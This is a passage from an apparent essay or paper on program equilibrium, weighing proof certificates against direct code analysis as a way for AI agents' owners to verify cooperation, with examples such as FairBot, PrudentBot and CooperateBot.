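A could analyse B's code indefinitely without reaching an answer. A certificate replaces this analysis with a check that A is sure to finish, because the supplied proof has a fixed length, however complicated B's code is and however new its scheme is. This works if the owners share a language, if the accepted properties describe behaviour that secures cooperation, and if B's owner can afford to produce a proof. A marketplace that requires a short, standard cooperation module could meet all three conditions. The owner of an agent whose choices come directly from a large neural network can't meet the last one, because nobody knows how to produce the proof.

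Sceptics can reply that the owners have merely swapped a choice among schemes for a choice among logics, models and definitions. This objection is strongest when rival groups have already built incompatible languages, or when owners want different things. No translation can settle whether CooperateBot deserves cooperation, or whether one owner should accept 0.8 while the other gets 2.4.

Choosing a specification is usually less work than analysing programs, though. A's owner can study Duclaux and colleagues' ten definitions once and then use them for every counterpart. An owner who relies on recognisers also has to decide which schemes deserve cooperation, and to reconsider whenever a new one appears. But certificates can miss some opportunities to cooperate, because programs that analyse each other directly, as in the FairBot and PrudentBot example, sometimes cooperate even when their owners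 would never have agreed on a definition.
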